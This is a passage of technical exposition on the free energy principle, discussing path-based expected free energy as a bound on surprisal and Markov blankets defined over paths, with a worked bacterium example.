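where the entropy is for that particular path A, averaged over the external paths. The formulation assumes that noise in the particular states is negligible. The sensory path then follows exactly from the external and autonomous paths, so the entropy is zero and G_path equals the surprisal of the autonomous path. This is why the 2022 account denies that expected free energy is a bound.

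If the senses are noisy and the paths are discrete, G_path is again an upper bound on surprisal. Suppose a bacterium has a probability of 0.25 of swimming left over the next second, a surprisal of 1.39 nats. If its receptor responds to nutrient without error, G_path is also 1.39. If the receptor gives the wrong reading 20% of the time, whatever the nutrient level, the entropy of the reading given the nutrient level is 0.50 nats, which raises G_path to 1.89.

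For continuous paths, the entropy of a density falls without limit as the density narrows, instead of approaching zero. The equality therefore depends on a convention that gives a fully determined path zero uncertainty, such as dividing each variable's range into small cells of fixed size. Friston's 2019 corollary for single autonomous states had the same kind of difficulty.

Markov blankets are also much easier to find when they are defined over paths. Suppose that external and internal states don't act on each other directly, external states don't act on active states, internal states don't act on sensory states, and each variable has its own independent noise. The probability of a joint path then splits into factors that involve only the external and blanket paths and factors that involve only the internal and blanket paths. The internal and external paths are therefore independent given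 the initial particular state and the entire blanket path. Biehl's four-variable system has no blanket at its steady state, but it has one in this sense. Its internal states can hold information about external states that the current blanket state no longer carries, but only if the blanket carried it earlier.

The surprisal in this formulation is predictive, so it depends on where the system starts and not on how unusual the resulting states are in the long run.

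The equality makes exact Friston's 2019 claim that the likeliest path approximately minimises expected free energy. That approximation is poor while a system is far from its steady state. With G_path, the likeliest autonomous path has the lowest expected free energy over any period, as long as sensory noise is negligible. But this is true of any process, because the likeliest path is by definition the one with the lowest surprisal. G_path also has no counterpart to D. It compares the system's dynamics only with themselves, so it cannot measure how far a system is from settling or show whether it ever will.
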